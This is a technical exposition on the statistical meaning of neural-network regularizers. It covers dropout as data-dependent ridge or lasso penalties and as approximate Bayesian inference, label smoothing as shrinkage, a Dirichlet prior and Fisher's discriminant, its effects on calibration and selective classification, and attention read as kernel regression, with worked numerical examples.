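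The penalty also grows with the amount of data, because each $\|c_j\|^2$ is a sum over observations. Duplicating the whole dataset doubles both terms of the expected loss and leaves the solution unchanged. A ridge penalty that does not depend on $n$, such as the best Bayesian penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, would matter half as much after the duplication. At a fixed $p$, dropout therefore leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) gives an example in which the rescaled estimate never converges to the true coefficients unless they are all zero. The paper also proves that dropout shrinks the fitted values even when there are more coefficients than observations and least squares could fit the data perfectly.

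Some methods for making networks sparse adjust each weight's keep probability during training so that larger weights are more likely to survive. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin*, prove that in linear regression with standardized data this amounts to a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the weight. For example, if weight $w$ survives with probability $|w|/(|w|+\lambda)$, the variance of its mask is $\lambda/|w|$ and the corresponding penalty is proportional to $|w|$. This is the classical lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients exactly to zero, whereas ordinary dropout, with its fixed rate, only shrinks them.

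### Logistic regression and rare features

In logistic regression, the predicted probability that $y_i = 1$ is $\pi_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, with $z_i = x_i^\top b$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{z_i}) - y_iz_i$. Masking leaves the mean of $z_i$ unchanged, so it does not change the average of the label term $-y_iz_i$. It raises the average of $\log(1+e^{z_i})$ because that function is convex. This increase is the dropout penalty, and it does not depend on the labels.

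Wager, Wang and Liang approximate the increase by a second-order Taylor expansion, which gives half the curvature of the function times the variance of the masked $z_i$. The curvature is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, so the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_j b_j^2 \sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2.$$

The inner sum sets how strongly dropout penalizes coefficient $j$. When divided by $n$ and evaluated at the true coefficients, it estimates the $j$th diagonal entry of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as that coefficient moves away from its best value. To this order of approximation, dropout is ridge regression after dividing each feature by the square root of its diagonal entry.

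An observation adds to the penalty on a coefficient only if the feature is present and the prediction is uncertain. Suppose a rare word appears once in each of 10 documents, and the model gives each document a probability of 0.95. The inner sum is $10 \times 0.0475 = 0.475$. For a common word that appears in 500 documents with a predicted probability of 0.6, it is $500 \times 0.24 = 120$. Dropout therefore penalizes a coefficient of the same size about 250 times as heavily on the common word. Rarity accounts for a factor of 50, which standardizing the columns before using ridge would reproduce. The confident predictions account for the remaining factor of five. A rare word gets this further reduction only if it appears alongside other features that help make the prediction confident.

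Wager, Wang and Liang tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. They gave all features the same expected squared size, so that standardizing alone could not explain any advantage for dropout. With 75 training examples and well-tuned penalties, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active useful feature, compared with 66% for ridge-penalized logistic regression. Over all test cases, most of which contained no signal, the figures were 55% and 53%.

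On six document-classification datasets, dropout was 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the ridge penalty. Because dropout's penalty doesn't depend on labels, it can also be estimated from additional unlabeled documents, which improved accuracy further on five of the six datasets. In *Dropout Regularization in Extended Generalized Linear Models based on Double Exponential Families* (2023), Lütke Schwienhorst, Kock and colleagues extend the result to models that predict the spread of the outcome as well as its mean, and again find that dropout favours rare but important features.

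A different argument suggests that the ridge interpretation understates dropout's benefit for text. Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014), in *Altitude Training*, assume that word counts are independent given a document's topic. Dropout with $p = 0.5$ then trains the classifier on documents with about half their words missing. Removing half the words halves the mean of the classifier's score but divides its standard deviation by only $\sqrt2$, so the halved documents are harder to classify. If the mean score on whole documents is 2.5 standard deviations from the decision boundary, the error rate is 0.6% on those documents and 3.9% on halved ones. A classifier that does well on halved documents will therefore do much better on whole ones.

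For a vocabulary of $d$ words, this reduces the upper bound on excess risk from order $\sqrt{d/n}$ to order $d/n$, ignoring logarithms, plus a term that shrinks as documents get longer. A ridge-type penalty in linear regression improves the error only by a constant factor, according to the same paper. The theorem requires long documents and a signal spread over many words. Its excess risk is relative to the best classifier for the truncated documents, though dropout does not move the ideal decision boundary in this topic model.

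### When the dropped terms matter

The quadratic approximation fails when the model becomes very confident. Consider one observation with a single input equal to 1, and let $p = 0.5$. The exact dropout penalty is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{2b}) + \tfrac12\log 2 - \log(1+e^b).$$

The table compares it with the quadratic approximation and with a ridge penalty chosen to match it near zero.

| Coefficient $b$ | Exact dropout penalty | Quadratic approximation | Ridge, $b^2/8$ |
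|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 0.203 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 | 12.5 |

At $b = 1$ the approximation is almost perfect. At $b = 10$ the approximate penalty is close to zero because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is, whereas the exact penalty has levelled off near $\frac12\log 2$. The ridge penalty keeps growing with $b$. The exact penalty is bounded here because deleting the only input makes the prediction 50%, which gives the same loss however large the coefficient is.

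*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) analyzes the exact penalty for linear classifiers. It proves that the penalty can stay bounded, can fall as a weight grows, and need not be convex, although the sum of the loss and the penalty always is. The paper also constructs some data sources that suit dropout better than an L2 penalty and others that suit the L2 penalty better. However, in a newsgroup-classification task, Wager, Wang and Liang found that the approximate penalty was accurate for most of training and got only slightly worse as predictions became very confident. Models trained with it performed similarly to models trained with actual dropout.

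### What averaging over masks leaves out

These derivations average the loss over all possible masks, whereas training draws new masks at each step. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, distinguish dropout's explicit effect, which is the change in the expected loss, from its implicit effect, which comes from the gradient noise. To separate the two, they averaged each update over several masks, which reduces the noise without changing the expected loss. In small language models this worsened validation performance, and adding the missing noise back restored it, so the noise contributed to dropout's benefit in those models.

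Clara and colleagues analyze this noise in linear regression. They run gradient descent with a small fixed step size, and at each step they draw one mask that deletes whole features. Averaged over masks and data, the coefficients converge exponentially fast to the average penalized solution. The coefficients themselves keep fluctuating if $X^\top X$ is invertible and every feature is correlated with at least one other. At the penalized solution, the gradient is zero only on average over masks. When one of two correlated features drops out, the other's coefficient moves to compensate, and it moves back when both are present.

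The extra variance is at most proportional to the step size. It disappears when the features are orthogonal, because deleting one feature then does not change the best coefficient for another. In general, dropout converges to the ridge-type solution only if the coefficients are averaged over training, which removes the extra variance. The expected squared distance between the averaged coefficients and that solution falls like $1/k$ after $k$ steps.

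They also study a variant that computes the ordinary gradient first and then randomly skips the updates of some coefficients. If $X^\top X$ is invertible and the steps are small enough, this variant converges to least squares without shrinkage. The penalty therefore comes from making predictions with features missing, not from updating a random subset of coefficients.

Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, extend the analysis to SGD on a stream of new observations. With a small enough fixed step size, the influence of the coefficients' starting values decays exponentially fast, and their distribution converges to a stable one. The running average of the coefficients is approximately normal around the ridge-type solution, and confidence intervals based on this approximation had nearly the intended coverage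 in simulations.

*To Drop or Not to Drop* (Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) gives an excess-risk bound for a single-layer model. With dropout, the expected loss curves upwards in every coefficient, even if some features are redundant. For suitable losses, this curvature gives a bound of order $1/n$ up to logarithms, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in general for convex losses without it. The bound applies to predictions on inputs with dropout noise, so it does not directly give the error on complete inputs.

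### Hidden layers and low-rank solutions

Dropping hidden units produces a different kind of penalty. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, or equivalently the approximation of a data matrix $M$ by a product $UV^\top$. Hidden unit $j$ contributes the product $u_jv_j^\top$ of one column from each factor. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, show that the expected squared error with dropout on these units is exactly

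$$\|M - UV^\top\|_F^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|u_j\|^2\|v_j\|^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The derivation is the same variance calculation as before, but the penalty now multiplies the weights of two layers.

Many factor pairs give the same product $A = UV^\top$, and training can choose the cheapest. The smallest possible value of $\sum_j\|u_j\|\|v_j\|$ is the nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of $A$. The dropout penalty squares each term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $k$ squares is at least the square of the sum divided by $k$, with equality when all hidden units contribute equally. If $k$ is at least the rank of $A$, one can always mix the hidden units to make their contributions equal. The cheapest dropout penalty for a given $A$ is therefore

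$$\frac{1-p}{pk}\,\|A\|_*^2.$$

This penalty can remove weak directions completely, which ridge never does. Suppose $M$ has singular values 10 and 1, with $p = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, so the multiplier is 0.2. The solution subtracts 0.2 times the sum of the shrunken singular values from each original one, and sets any negative result to zero. Here it subtracts 1.67, which reduces the larger value to 8.33 and the smaller to zero. A ridge penalty on the entries of $A$ with the same multiplier would keep 83% of both.

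The factor $1/k$ limits this effect. Replacing each hidden unit with two copies whose weights are divided by $\sqrt2$ leaves the product unchanged and halves the penalty. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) concludes that dropout at a fixed rate does not limit the number of hidden units. Cavazza and colleagues make the penalty independent of width by lowering the keep probability as the network gets wider. Calling dropout a low-rank regularizer without specifying how its rate depends on width is therefore misleading.

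For networks with nonlinear layers, Wei and colleagues return to a Taylor expansion. If dropout acts on a layer with activations $h_j$, the expected loss $\ell$ rises by approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j^2}.$$

Dropout penalizes active units when the loss curves sharply in response to them. No fixed ridge penalty on the weights has this form, which is consistent with plain ridge failing to replace dropout in Rudoler and colleagues' digit classifiers. The derivation keeps the part of the second derivative that comes from the loss's curvature in the network's outputs and drops the part that comes from the network's own curvature. The expansion also assumes small disturbances, but deleting half of a layer is a large one.

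*Explicit Dropout* (2026) reviews exact results for two-layer networks, where the data-dependent penalty directly controls a bound on the error on new data, but notes that this formulation has limitations for attention-based architectures. *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (2020) derives the convergence rate of gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the averaged objective, which again leaves out the noise from individual masks.

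Dropout can also delete every path from input to output in a deep network, a problem that no penalty describes. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) proves that this lack of paths can make training break down in deep networks without bias terms. In a fully connected network with 50 hidden layers of three units each and $p = 0.5$, only 0.13% of masks keep at least one unit in every layer. With 100 units per layer the risk is negligible, so the problem matters mainly for very narrow or sparsely connected networks.

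### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Ridge is a posterior mean, and dropout also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the random masks represent uncertainty about the weights. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derives this interpretation with variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the member of a simpler family of distributions that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. In the family the paper uses, columns of the weight matrices are randomly deleted, which is equivalent to dropping units.

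Minimizing the divergence means minimizing the sum of two terms. The first is the average negative log-likelihood under random deletions. Drawing one mask per observation gives an unbiased estimate of this term, which is the ordinary dropout loss. The second term keeps the approximation close to the prior, and the derivation reduces it approximately to weight decay. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore approximately fits this family to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions. The result holds for any depth and nonlinearity, but it does not bound how far even the best member of the family is from the true posterior.

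The practical result is Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs to measure the model's uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far beyond the data. An ordinary dropout network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. The prediction from Monte Carlo dropout was also implausible, but the wide spread of outputs showed that it was unreliable.

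In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) object that this uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that if the dropout rate and the regularizer are fixed, duplicating the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, for the same reason that duplication left the penalized solution unchanged in linear regression.

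A one-coefficient model shows how large the discrepancy can be. Let every input equal 1, the least-squares coefficient be 2 and the noise variance be 1. With a weak prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 10,000. With $p = 0.9$ and no weight decay, the dropout prediction is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.6 for any number of observations. That standard deviation depends on the size of the coefficient and the dropout rate, neither of which measures how much information the data contain about the coefficient. Gal and Ghahramani's formula reduces weight decay as the dataset grows, but that would not shrink the spread here, which comes entirely from the masks.

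*Concrete Dropout* (2017) proposes learning the dropout rate from the data as a remedy. On images of handwritten digits, the learned rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in the third hidden layer and the output layer changed relatively little. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning the rate improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee about how far it remains from exact Bayesian inference. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) likewise says that the masks make predictions more diverse but don't explore the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior.

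Osband and colleagues propose training an ensemble instead. Each member fits a noisy copy of the outcomes, and its output includes its own fixed random function, which represents a draw from the prior. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the trained members are exact samples from the posterior, so their spread shrinks at the correct rate as data accumulate. For deep networks, the method is again an approximation.

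## Proofs that label smoothing acts like shrinkage, a prior or a linear discriminant

Label smoothing changes the training labels, unlike early stopping and dropout. A classifier with $K$ classes computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and converts these scores into probabilities $q_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_l e^{z_l}$. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy $-\log q_c$, where $c$ is the correct class, so its target is a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Smoothing of strength $\alpha$ spreads a fraction $\alpha$ of this target evenly over all $K$ classes, so the target becomes $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct class and $\alpha/K$ for every other class. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

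### A finite target for the logits

Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the other nine by a gap $g$. The ordinary cross-entropy is $\log(1+9e^{-g})$, which falls whenever $g$ rises, so no finite gap minimizes it. Smoothing adds a cost for the gap:

$$\log(1+9e^{-g}) + 0.09\,g.$$

This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. At a gap of $g$, the correct class's probability is $e^g$ times that of any other class, so the best gap is $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about 4.5. The loss is 0.50 at that gap and 0.90 at a gap of 10. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) gives the general formula for the best gap, $\ln(K/\alpha + 1 - K)$.

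The difference matters most when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. Larger weights can then always lower the ordinary cross-entropy, so something else, such as early stopping, has to limit the model's confidence. With label smoothing, the loss on each example limits it.

### Shrinkage that does not fade with data

A fully flexible model can fit the probabilities at each input independently. Suppose one input appears $n$ times in the training data, and a fraction $f_k$ of its labels are in class $k$. The average target for that class is $(1-\alpha)f_k + \alpha/K$, and cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target:

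$$q_k = (1-\alpha)f_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

This identity is exact for such a model. Label smoothing moves the observed frequency towards $1/K$, leaving it at $1-\alpha$ times its original distance from $1/K$.

Statisticians have long shrunk frequencies with add-one smoothing, which counts one imaginary observation in each class. If class $k$ has $C_k$ real observations, the estimate is

$$\frac{C_k+1}{n+K} = \frac{n}{n+K}\,f_k + \frac{K}{n+K}\cdot\frac{1}{K}.$$

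This estimate is also a weighted average of the observed frequency and $1/K$, but its weight on $1/K$ goes to zero as data accumulate. The table shows both estimates for two classes when 90% of the observations are positive.

| Observations | Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.833 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.892 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.900 |

If the true probability is 0.9, the raw frequency over $n$ observations has variance $0.09/n$. Label smoothing multiplies this variance by 0.81 and adds a squared bias of 0.0016. It therefore lowers the expected squared error for up to 10 observations and raises it for 11 or more. At 10,000 observations, the expected squared error with smoothing is about 180 times that of the raw frequency.

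The predictions therefore never converge to the true probabilities, much as dropout at a fixed rate leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. Inverting the formula gives the correction $(q_k - \alpha/K)/(1-\alpha)$, which turns 0.86 back into 0.90. Yamasaki and Tanaka prove that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the corrected probabilities are the true ones. With a finite sample, the correction can give values that are not probabilities, as in the ten-class example, where it turns a prediction of 0.99 into 1.09.

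They also propose a variant that smooths the model's probabilities as well as the labels before comparing them. It needs no correction and gives the logits no finite target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18 misclassified 7.0% of test images with this variant and 7.8% with label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.2$. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the figures were 7.4% and 9.5%. The finite target seems to have hurt accuracy in this experiment, contrary to the usual explanation of why label smoothing works. But the experiment used the test data to choose which stage of training to evaluate, so the error rates are probably somewhat too low.

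The variant's loss on any one example is bounded, which limits the influence of wrong labels but also makes less use of correct ones. Ordinary label smoothing has no such bound, because its loss keeps growing with the size of the logits. In one of the paper's examples, where a logistic model is exactly right and $\alpha = 0.2$, the variant needs about 28% more data than ordinary logistic regression to estimate the coefficients equally accurately. When 5% of the data were copies of a single very atypical point, stronger smoothing generally gave smaller errors.

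Shrinking every class towards $1/K$ does not change which class is most likely. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020) reach this result another way in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*. They note that label smoothing has the same average target as randomly replacing some labels, and show that the most likely class stays the same as long as the correct label remains more probable than any particular wrong one, which holds for every $\alpha$ below 1. The distortion is largest where the classes overlap least. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a class probability of 1 drops to 0.91, while a probability of 0.5 drops only to 0.46. Li and colleagues therefore propose smoothing less where the classes overlap little.

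### The same loss as a penalty and as a prior

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution over classes. Up to a constant, the loss on an example is

$$(1-\alpha)(-\log q_c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Label smoothing is therefore ordinary cross-entropy, slightly down-weighted, plus a penalty for departing from uniform predictions. This is exact for any model, whereas the shrinkage formula requires a fully flexible one.

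For two classes, the divergence equals $\log\cosh(z/2)$, where $z$ is the difference between the logits. It is close to $z^2/8$ when $z$ is small and grows linearly with $|z|$ when $z$ is large. In a linear classifier with $z_i = x_i^\top b$, summing the small-$z$ approximation over the observations gives $b^\top X^\top Xb/8$, a ridge-type penalty that depends on the data, like dropout's. In linear regression, a penalty proportional to $b^\top X^\top Xb$ would shrink every least-squares coefficient by the same fraction, unlike plain ridge.

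The penalty goes to infinity if any class's probability goes to zero. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, consider this a drawback for language models, which should be able to assign zero probability to ungrammatical continuations. Reversing the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)$ gives the confidence penalty, which never exceeds $\log K$.

Tuned label smoothing and a tuned confidence penalty gave similar results on translation, measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. On a large German–English dataset, the score was 31.1 without a penalty, 31.7 with label smoothing, 31.6 with the confidence penalty and 32.0 with a penalty between the two. On a smaller German–English dataset, it was 35.7 without a penalty, 37.2 with label smoothing and 37.5 with either the confidence penalty or a penalty between the two. In these models,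 the benefit seems to come from discouraging confident predictions in general, so the improvement from label smoothing is weak evidence for any interpretation that depends on its exact formula.

The same formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior for a set of probabilities, with density proportional to $\prod_k q_k^{a_k-1}$. Set every $a_k$ to $1+\beta/K$. After one label in class $c$, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

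$$\log q_c + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_k \log q_k.$$

Dividing by $-(1+\beta)$ gives the label-smoothing loss with $\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$. Minimizing that loss therefore finds the most probable value of $q$, the maximum a posteriori estimate. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) gives this proof, adapted from an earlier one. The proof assumes that the prior on the class probabilities is the same for every input, so a blurred photograph gets the same prior as a sharp one. This prior is on the model's outputs, whereas the Gaussian prior behind ridge is on the coefficients.

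This derivation shows why the effect of label smoothing does not fade as the dataset grows. Add-one smoothing is the maximum a posteriori estimate with every $a_k = 2$ and one prior for the whole dataset, whereas the label-smoothing loss includes the prior once for each example. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta$ is $1/9$, so every real label comes with a ninth of an imaginary one. Ten observations bring about 1.1 imaginary observations, and 10,000 bring about 1,111. Meister and colleagues describe label smoothing as add-$\gamma$ smoothing of the label distribution, which is accurate if each label is treated as a separate sample of size one. Including the prior once per example would be correct if the examples had unrelated class probabilities, but a network learns by sharing information between examples. When several examples have the same probabilities, the prior enters the loss several times for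 the same distribution.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, separates two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. Its weights put the two class averages as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each class. If the classes have mean inputs $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

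*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) proves that label smoothing leads to the same direction when the inputs are Gaussian. The result covers any convex penalty on the logits that gives each example a finite best logit. Training then pulls all the logits toward that target.

To follow the proof, code the labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and multiply each input by its label, so that a positive logit always means a correct answer. With Gaussian inputs, the logit $w^\top x$ is also Gaussian, and the expected loss depends only on its mean $m = w^\top\mu$ and its standard deviation $s = \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. At a fixed mean, more spread never lowers the expected value of a convex loss. Making $w$ longer multiplies $m$ and $s$ by the same factor, so the ratio $s/m$ depends only on the direction of $w$. The best direction is the one with the smallest ratio, and the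 length of $w$ then moves the logits towards their target. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$(w^\top\mu)^2 \le (w^\top\Sigma w)(\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu),$$

with equality when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This is Fisher's direction.

In an infinite Gaussian population, ordinary logistic regression also finds Fisher's direction, so the two methods differ only in finite samples. If the training data are separable, gradient descent on ordinary cross-entropy tends towards the direction with the largest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Label smoothing gives the logits a finite target, so every example affects the solution. If the loss around the target is exactly quadratic and there are more examples than dimensions, minimizing it is least squares with the outcomes set to plus or minus the target. The solution is then Fisher's direction computed from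 the sample, for any distribution of inputs. The label-smoothing loss is only approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the equivalence is also approximate, and it is closer when the logits cluster tightly around the target.

Ordinary training and training with a logit penalty differ most clearly in a model where one direction contains the signal and all the others contain noise. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of examples, both large. Above $d/N = 1/2$, a linear classifier can separate even randomly labelled points, so ordinary training can fit the labels partly through noise. Beck and colleagues show that a logit penalty raises the critical ratio for fitting through noise to 1. If $N > d$, only weights along the signal can give every example exactly its best logit, so training finds the signal and classifies new data perfectly.

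The proof requires a signal direction with no noise. Otherwise the logits cannot all reach the target, and perfect accuracy is impossible. The benefit still holds approximately when this noise is small. With $d/N = 0.7$ and some noise along the signal, the penalty helps in the paper's simulations only if the noise in the other directions is large enough. Weight decay did not shift the critical ratio in the same way, but the paper reports only one weight-decay strength. With a very weak logit penalty, the classifier first overfits and reaches the right solution much later, a delayed improvement called grokking.

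The penalized classifier's accuracy also does not depend on the scale of the noise directions when $d < N$. The loss depends only on the logits, and multiplying an input by ten while dividing its weight by ten leaves every logit unchanged. Dropout in linear regression is insensitive to units for a similar reason.

To test non-Gaussian inputs, Beck and colleagues simulated noise from Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values, using 1,000 dimensions and 1,500 examples. Turning on the penalty abruptly changed the direction of the weights. Making it stronger strongly affected their length but had little effect on their direction, especially when the noise was nearly Gaussian. With very heavy tails, the direction still varied at small penalties.

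They also trained a linear classifier to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, using 1,000 examples and 512 features from a ResNet-18 that they did not train further. As predicted, its accuracy jumped when they added a penalty and then levelled off. Enlarging the part of the features unrelated to the class averages greatly reduced the unpenalized classifier's accuracy but had much less effect on the penalized one. This supports the theory for features that a network has already learned, but does not test whether label smoothing has the same effect while the network is still learning them. All their simulations and image tests penalize the squared logit instead of using label smoothing, so applying the results to label smoothing relies on the theory's prediction that the form of the penalty matters little.

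### Calibration in instruction-tuned language models

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on examples of requests and good responses. It often makes the model overconfident. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

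Label smoothing would make a perfectly fitted model's calibration worse, since the model would assign a probability of 86% to events that happen 90% of the time. Smoothing can help calibration only if its bias offsets overconfidence from another source. Huang and colleagues tested this on three language models, each tuned on three instruction datasets with and without smoothing of 0.1. The table gives calibration errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after tuning on two of the datasets.

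| Model | Alpaca, without | Alpaca, with | Tulu 3, without | Tulu 3, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Label smoothing reduced the calibration error in all 27 combinations of model, tuning data and test, and it changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. (One set of scores is identical for Mistral and Gemma 2, probably because of a copying error.) In the Llama 3 models, however, the improvement decreased as the parameter count fell from 8 billion to 3 billion to 1 billion.

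Huang and colleagues attribute this to small hidden states combined with large vocabularies. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its hidden state, a vector with $D$ entries, by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item. If each entry of the hidden state is bounded, and so is the factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, then the length of the logit vector is at most proportional to $\sqrt D$. A small $D$ therefore limits how far one logit can rise above the rest, while a large vocabulary gives the model more alternatives to spread its probability over. Such a model may be unable to become overconfident, in which case smoothing has nothing to correct.

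This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the limit also depends on the size of the weights and activations. With $D = 2{,}048$ and a vocabulary of 128,000, a model whose constant of proportionality is 1 could still be almost certain of a single word. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has a larger vocabulary, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and benefited most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its cap on the size of the logits, but a cap by itself should limit confidence.

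### Ranking predictions by confidence

Calibration matches a model's confidence to its accuracy on average, but that confidence may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 75% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Selective classification depends on this distinction because it accepts a model's confident predictions and rejects the rest, perhaps referring them to a person.

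Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing worsens the ranking of predictions by top probability, and so harms selective classification. If the shrinkage formula held exactly, smoothing would replace each top probability $\pi$ with $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha/K$, which would leave the ranking unchanged. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a model that labels each pixel of a street scene, varying only the strength of smoothing within each comparison. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate over all predictions but raised it among the most confident ones, and stronger smoothing raised it further. When they required an error rate of at most 1% on accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed models had to reject almost every image. Smaller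 tests on text and tabular data gave the same result, though the effect was weaker on tabular data.

The problem grew when they added sketches of the same classes, which the models had not seen in training. Among the most confident 10% of all predictions, a 50-layer classifier made 168 errors without smoothing, 470 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 905 with $\alpha = 0.3$. Errors on sketches rose from 74 to 647.

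Their explanation starts from the difference between the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses. For the largest logit, this difference is

$$\alpha\left(\pi - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is now the true probability that the predicted class is correct. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the logit down hardest when the prediction is most likely to be right. With 1,000 classes, the push is nearly five times as strong at $\pi = 0.95$ as at $\pi = 0.2$. If the model fits some inputs worse than others, it can be equally confident in both predictions, and smoothing then lowers its confidence more in the better one. A fully flexible model with enough data would have no such uneven fit, which is why the shrinkage formula misses the effect.

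Measurements on new images agree with this account. At equal confidence, the smoothed classifier had larger top logits on its errors than on its correct answers, while the ordinary classifier showed little difference. Xia and colleagues could therefore undo much of the damage without retraining. They divided each prediction's logits by a measure of their overall size, tuned on held-out images, and ranked predictions by the largest rescaled logit. This greatly improved selective classification for the smoothed models and barely changed it for the ordinary ones.

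## The algebra that turns attention into kernel regression and recurrent layers into online least squares

Early stopping, dropout and label smoothing affect how training sets a network's weights. Attention is part of the network and runs whenever a language model processes text, so its equivalence with a classical estimator describes what a layer computes on each input.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get the token's query, key and value. Softmax attention, the standard kind, compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token so far and averages their values $v_i$:

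$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q^\top k_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top k_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the largest products. Transformers usually set it to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key.

Kernel regression, which Nadaraya and Watson introduced in 1964, has the same form. Given inputs $k_i$ with outcomes $v_i$, its prediction at a new input $q$ is

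$$\frac{\sum_i K(k_i - q)\,v_i}{\sum_j K(k_j - q)}, \qquad K(u) = e^{-\|u\|^2/(2h^2)}.$$

This $K$ is the Gaussian kernel, and its bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The prediction is also a least-squares fit, because this weighted average is the constant $m$ that minimizes $\sum_i K(k_i-q)\|v_i - m\|^2$. Kernel regression therefore fits a new constant for every query.

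### The identity for keys of equal length

Expanding the squared distance gives $\|k_i - q\|^2 = \|k_i\|^2 + \|q\|^2 - 2q^\top k_i$, so the Gaussian kernel splits into three factors:

$$e^{-\|q\|^2/(2h^2)}\; e^{-\|k_i\|^2/(2h^2)}\; e^{q^\top k_i/h^2}.$$

The factor with $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one. If all keys have the same length, the factor with $\|k_i\|^2$ cancels too, leaving softmax attention with $\tau = h^2$. The equivalence is therefore exact when the keys have equal length and the temperature equals the squared bandwidth, the two conditions that Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025) state in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*.

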